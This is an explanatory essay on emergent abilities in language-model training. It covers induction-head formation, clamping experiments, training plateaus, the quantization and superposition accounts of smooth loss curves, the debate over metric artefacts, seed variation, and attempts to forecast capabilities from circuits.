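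The researchers also ablated heads one at a time and found that in small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads. They did not ablate heads in their largest models, and they had only 15 checkpoints of each. In those models, some broader change, such as learning to pass information between layers, could have produced both the induction heads and other circuits that use context.

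### Clamping sub-circuits to find the cause of a plateau

The blended keys show that the transition depends on induction heads, but not why the heads form so abruptly. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) investigated this with a method they call *clamping*. They supplied the correct output of one part of the circuit from the first training step onwards and let the network learn the rest.

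If a plateau arises because several parts have to develop together, supplying some of them should shorten it. For example, under the growth law, a pathway of three weights that all start at 0.1 reaches half its final strength at $t \approx 9.1$. Fixing one weight at its final value of 1 cuts this to 2.3, and fixing two cuts it to 0.6 and removes the slow start.

Singh and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on a version of the character-labelling task that only in-context learning can solve. The network soon learned to choose one of the two labels in the context, but for a long time its choice was right in only 50% of cases. Accuracy then rose to 99.99% as induction heads formed.

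For the clamping experiments, the researchers kept only one head in the second layer:

| What the researchers supplied | How the loss fell |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 updates |
| Attention to the previous token | Almost the same |
| All of layer 1's work | Plateau, then a drop over about 75,000 updates |
| Copying of the label to the output | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 updates |
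| Layer 1's work and copying | Nearly smooth from the start |
| Layer 1's work and matching | Smooth from the start |

"What needs to go right for an induction head?" (2024) concludes that three sub-circuits together cause induction heads to form suddenly. One records the previous token, another matches the query to the right key, and the third copies the label to the output. Researchers had already suspected that the first two were involved, but most had assumed that copying was easy to learn.

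The sub-circuits also explained why some data delayed the transition. With more image classes, the network took longer to learn matching but not copying, while more possible labels slowed the learning of copying but not matching. Either change delayed the drop in the loss, so the full network's loss curve was not enough to identify which sub-circuit was responsible.

This is stronger evidence than a series of checkpoints, because the researchers changed the course of training and observed the effect. But they supplied idealised outputs, and a half-formed sub-circuit in an ordinary run may affect the others differently. They write only that the interaction "may" explain the sudden change.

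Any one of the eight heads in the second layer could learn the task alone, but the transition came later than when all eight trained together. The extra heads therefore sped up learning, even though the finished network could do the task without them. A larger model might acquire some circuits sooner for the same reason.

### What happens during a plateau

Barak, Edelman and colleagues asked in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) whether a network makes any progress while its loss is flat. They used sparse parity, the task from Merrill and colleagues' grokking experiment. The answer is the product of the values at $k$ of $n$ positions, and a network that multiplies the values at only some of these $k$ positions does no better than one that guesses.

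Most of their networks showed no visible improvement for a long time, and then the error fell quickly. A random search that eventually found the right positions could also produce this pattern, but it should sometimes finish early by chance. With $n = 50$ and $k = 3$, there are 19,600 possible sets of positions. A search that tried one at random per step would typically need about 13,600 steps, but one run in ten would finish within about 2,100.

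Barak and colleagues saw no such early successes in a million training runs. When they trained networks from the same starting weights on different random batches, the networks took similar times to succeed. The starting weights therefore largely determined when the error would fall, long before it did.

The researchers attribute this to a slight difference in the gradient, averaged over the data, between weights on the relevant positions and weights on the others. Each update amplifies the relevant weights a little. For a simplified network, they proved that this gradual process produces a sudden drop in error. When the problem is large, the error stays at or above 49% for nearly all the time before the network succeeds, compared with 50% for guessing.

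The plateau depends on the network as well as the task. In wide networks whose neurons raised their input to the power $k$, the error fell steadily from the start.

A network can also rely on a simpler solution during a plateau. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024) reports that networks trained on Markov chains switch rapidly from counting single states to counting transitions. It also gives evidence that the simpler solution delays the better one, as gradient starvation would predict.

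### How sudden gains add up to a smooth curve

A language model's loss usually falls smoothly, which may seem odd if circuits form suddenly. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose that the smooth curve is an average over many sudden gains. They assume that a network's abilities consist of separate skills, which they call *quanta*, and that the network either has or lacks each one.

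The model also assumes that a few skills help with a great deal of text and most help with very little. The share of examples that need the $k$th most common skill is proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$, where $\alpha$ sets how quickly the skills become rarer. If a network learns the most common skills first, its loss after $n$ skills is approximately

$$L_n - L_\infty \propto n^{-\alpha}$$

where $L_\infty$ is the loss that would remain if it had learned them all. With $\alpha = 0.4$, doubling the number of skills removes 24% of the loss above this floor.

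Michaud and colleagues tested this on 500 versions of sparse parity, each with its own three positions, using $\alpha = 0.4$. The loss on each version stayed flat and then dropped at a different time, while the average loss fell smoothly. The most common version accounts for about 35% of the examples, but the hundredth for only 0.05%. A network could go from guessing to perfect answers on the hundredth version without visibly changing the average loss.

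The induction-head transition was visible in the loss curve partly because names and phrases often repeat in ordinary text, so one circuit could affect a large share of the predictions. Olsson and colleagues note that learning a skill such as arithmetic would barely change the curve.

The quantization model covers both senses of emergence. If every skill takes the same number of weights, a model twice as large has room for twice as many skills. If a skill that occurs half as often takes twice as long to learn, longer training also adds rarer skills, but doubling the training steps adds fewer than doubling the weights does. With $\alpha = 0.4$, doubling the steps removes 18% of the remaining loss, compared with 24% for doubling the weights.

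*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that this usually underestimates the benefit of longer training. It instead proposes the Domino model, in which the two kinds of doubling help equally. The Domino model seems to agree better with published results, although the paper does not claim that it fully describes them.

Real language also doesn't divide into separate skills as neatly as a set of 500 puzzles. Michaud and colleagues compared Pythia models of different sizes on about 10 million tokens. On some tokens the loss dropped abruptly at one size, but on most it improved at several sizes. They suggest that most predictions draw on several skills, which would fit their model. But many gradual improvements could produce the same curves, so the comparison doesn't establish that each underlying gain is sudden.

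### Learning many features at once

In the quantization model, networks learn skills in order, from common to rare. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, found that this order can disappear when a network has to pack many features into fewer dimensions. Olah calls this packing superposition, and it means that features share neurons.

Researchers trained a small network to reproduce 1,024 features, some of which occurred far more often than others. When each feature had its own dimension, the network learned them from most to least common, and by $t = 1{,}000$ it had learned only about the first 400. The researchers then used a fixed random projection to squeeze the features into fewer dimensions, such as 512. Every weight now received a mixture of common and rare features, and the errors on all the features fell at a similar rate.

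In the middle of training, the loss of the squeezed network was roughly proportional to $1/t$, whatever the frequencies of the features. In one setting, ten times as much training would reduce the loss by 90% with superposition, but by only 19% without it. The advantage was temporary because the squeezed network could not represent all the features exactly, so its loss eventually stopped falling.

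If language models learn this way, they do not have to learn common features before rare ones. A smooth loss curve could then come from many gradual gains at once instead of many sudden gains one after another. But in the version without superposition, each feature depends on a single weight, so it improves without a plateau even when learned alone. The experiment therefore concerns the order of learning, and does not show that superposition would make learning smoother for a circuit whose parts depend on each other. The network also had no attention, and Chen and colleagues cannot yet explain why the loss follows $1/t$.

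### Does the scoring create the jump?

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many reported jumps in ability with model size come from the choice of metric. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes them as saying that "nonlinear or discontinuous metrics produce seemingly emergent abilities". In the five-step task, for example, success on the whole task can look sudden even if accuracy on each step improves smoothly as models get larger.

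Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic. Instead of exact accuracy, which counts an answer only if every digit is right, they used *token edit distance*, the number of tokens one would have to change to correct the answer. According to Berti and colleagues, Schaeffer's team reported that performance then improved smoothly with model size. Using larger test sets, they also found that small models were already slightly better than chance. They produced artificial "emergence" in image networks by changing the score.

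Berti and colleagues object that a smoother score can measure the wrong thing. If a model answers 2724 to 4237 + 5487, it is one edit away from the correct answer, 9724, but wrong by 7,000. They also argue that some curves remained irregular under the new score. The first objection has some force for judging when a model can add, but less for judging whether it was making progress before then, because getting three of four digits right may reflect a partly working circuit.

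Other researchers found jumps that remain when the scoring method changes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) evaluated model checkpoints on MMLU and C-Eval, two collections of multiple-choice questions. Performance stayed near chance until the pretraining loss fell below a certain value, and then improved. They saw the same threshold when they measured the probability of the correct answer, or its squared error, instead of accuracy.

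This is a fairly strong reply because even a small, consistent improvement should show up in the probabilities. If a model gives four options equal logits, each has a probability of 25%, and raising the correct option's logit by 0.1 lifts its probability to 27%. But the models might have known many of the answers and lacked only the circuit that connects an answer to its letter.

Berti and colleagues also describe a 2025 experiment by Gu and colleagues, who mixed invented biographies into web text. When the biographies made up less than a certain share of the data, the models memorised almost none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. Above that share, the models learned the biographies, and the validation loss also changed abruptly. The critical share was lower for larger models. Gu and colleagues explain this as competition for limited capacity, in which a model stores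 the biographies only once doing so reduces the loss more than learning more of the web text would.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) likewise reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, change abruptly at the same point. It also notes that Schaeffer and colleagues accepted that some jumps could be real. Their objection is a good reason to distrust a jump seen only in exact accuracy, but it can't explain the induction-head transition or the biographies, where the jump appears in the loss.

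### Runs that differ only in their random seed

Jumps in ability as models get larger can also arise because researchers usually train only one model of each size. According to the updated survey by Berti and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained 200–250 small transformers at each of several sizes on counting and addition. Runs at the same size differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and other random choices. Near the size at which the ability seemed to emerge, the runs split into a group that mostly succeeded and a group that mostly failed. The share of successful runs rose smoothly as the models got larger.

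Suppose that successful runs score 90% and failed runs 10%:

| Model size | Share of runs that succeed | Average score | Possible result of a single run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 20% | 26% | 10% |
| Medium | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| Large | 80% | 74% | 90% |

The average rises steadily, but researchers who train one model of each size have a 64% chance of seeing a single clean jump, either between small and medium or between medium and large. The jump reflects a large difference between the models, but a different random seed could have put it elsewhere.

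The two groups also appeared under a continuous score. Zhao and colleagues took existing language models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, reset the last attention layer and the output weights to random values, and trained 80 versions further on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions. The distribution of losses still had more than one peak. This is some evidence that the split occurs in language models, but most of each model was already trained, so the experiment can't show how much complete training runs would differ.

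The parity experiments suggest one way such a split can arise. If the starting weights determine when a network leaves its plateau, some networks will have left it by any fixed stopping point and others won't. Longer training would give more of them time to leave. Using a larger model could also increase the number that leave in time, if the extra heads or neurons make the transition happen earlier.

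Berti and colleagues report that Sun and Wang (2025) analysed thousands of models from a public leaderboard and found no sharp jump in scores as model size increased on any of 12 benchmarks. An average over so many models can be smooth even if individual models change suddenly.

### Has circuit tracking predicted a capability?

Olsson and colleagues made the clearest successful prediction. They reasoned from the circuit's structure that blended keys would give a one-layer model an ability that such models otherwise lack, and they were right. But they already knew the ability and the circuit from other models, so they were predicting the effect of a design change rather than the arrival of a new capability.

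Researchers have also used theories of plateaus to predict timing. Berti and colleagues describe a theory by Zucchet and colleagues (2025) of how attention becomes focused. According to the theory, repeating the relevant token in the context should shorten the plateau. In experiments by Zucchet and colleagues, repetition made learning two to four times faster. Barak and colleagues relate training time to the number of positions in a parity task. Both analyses apply to small tasks whose solutions the researchers knew in advance.

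The network learns each sub-circuit much faster when the others are clamped, so Singh and colleagues suggest that short experiments might show how a change in the data would affect a long training run. They have not tested such a forecast. Their results on classes and labels explain delays they had already observed. Similarly, Nanda and colleagues could construct their progress measures for grokking only after finding the finished circuit.

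Berti and colleagues report that Li and colleagues (2025) tracked which blocks of neurons each token passed through as the large model OLMoE trained. The routes for different examples became more alike as the model improved, and this similarity had a correlation above 0.97 with accuracy on later tests. The similarity is useful for monitoring, but two quantities that both rise during training will often correlate strongly. The routes would predict accuracy only if they changed before it did, and by a consistent interval.

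Forecasts that ignore circuits have a better record so far. Berti and colleagues describe three kinds:

- *Sampling many answers.* If each of five steps is 30% reliable, the model succeeds 0.24% of the time. A test of 100 questions would probably show no successes, but 10,000 attempts would show about 24. Researchers can then follow the improvement long before ordinary accuracy rises.
- *Training small models on the task.* This brings the ability out at a smaller size. Snell and colleagues (2024) used the shift to forecast when larger models would acquire it without such training, up to about four times the scale of the models they had tested.
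- *Extrapolating the loss.* Chen and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one that studied superposition, predicted the loss of larger models and converted it into test performance. Their relative errors were about 5% for a model with 7 billion weights and 10% for one with 13 billion.

Measurements closer to the mechanism may help where the loss is misleading. Elhady and colleagues (2025), also in Berti's survey, trained Llama 2 further on Basque and other languages, with and without some English text. The two versions predicted the new language about equally well, but their accuracy on multiple-choice tests differed by up to seven percentage points. The version without English had lost nearly all its in-context learning within the first 2,000 steps, well before the accuracy gap appeared. The researchers detected this with a behavioural test and did not identify the circuit, but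 it is still an example of an early internal change that showed up later as a missing capability.

None of these studies used a partly formed circuit to forecast a capability that nobody had yet observed. One obstacle is that early signs can be ambiguous. Xu, for example, saw output variety rise early in heads that later took on quite different roles. Another obstacle is that researchers need to know which parts to look for, and a new capability has no finished circuit to consult.

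A more realistic test would start from a capability that a small model already has. Researchers could identify its sub-circuits there, look for them at early checkpoints of a larger model, and publish a prediction of when the transition will happen. They would need several seeds to see how much the timing varies. They should also compare their forecast with one based on the loss alone, because tracking the circuit is worth the extra work only if it predicts the transition more accurately or earlier.
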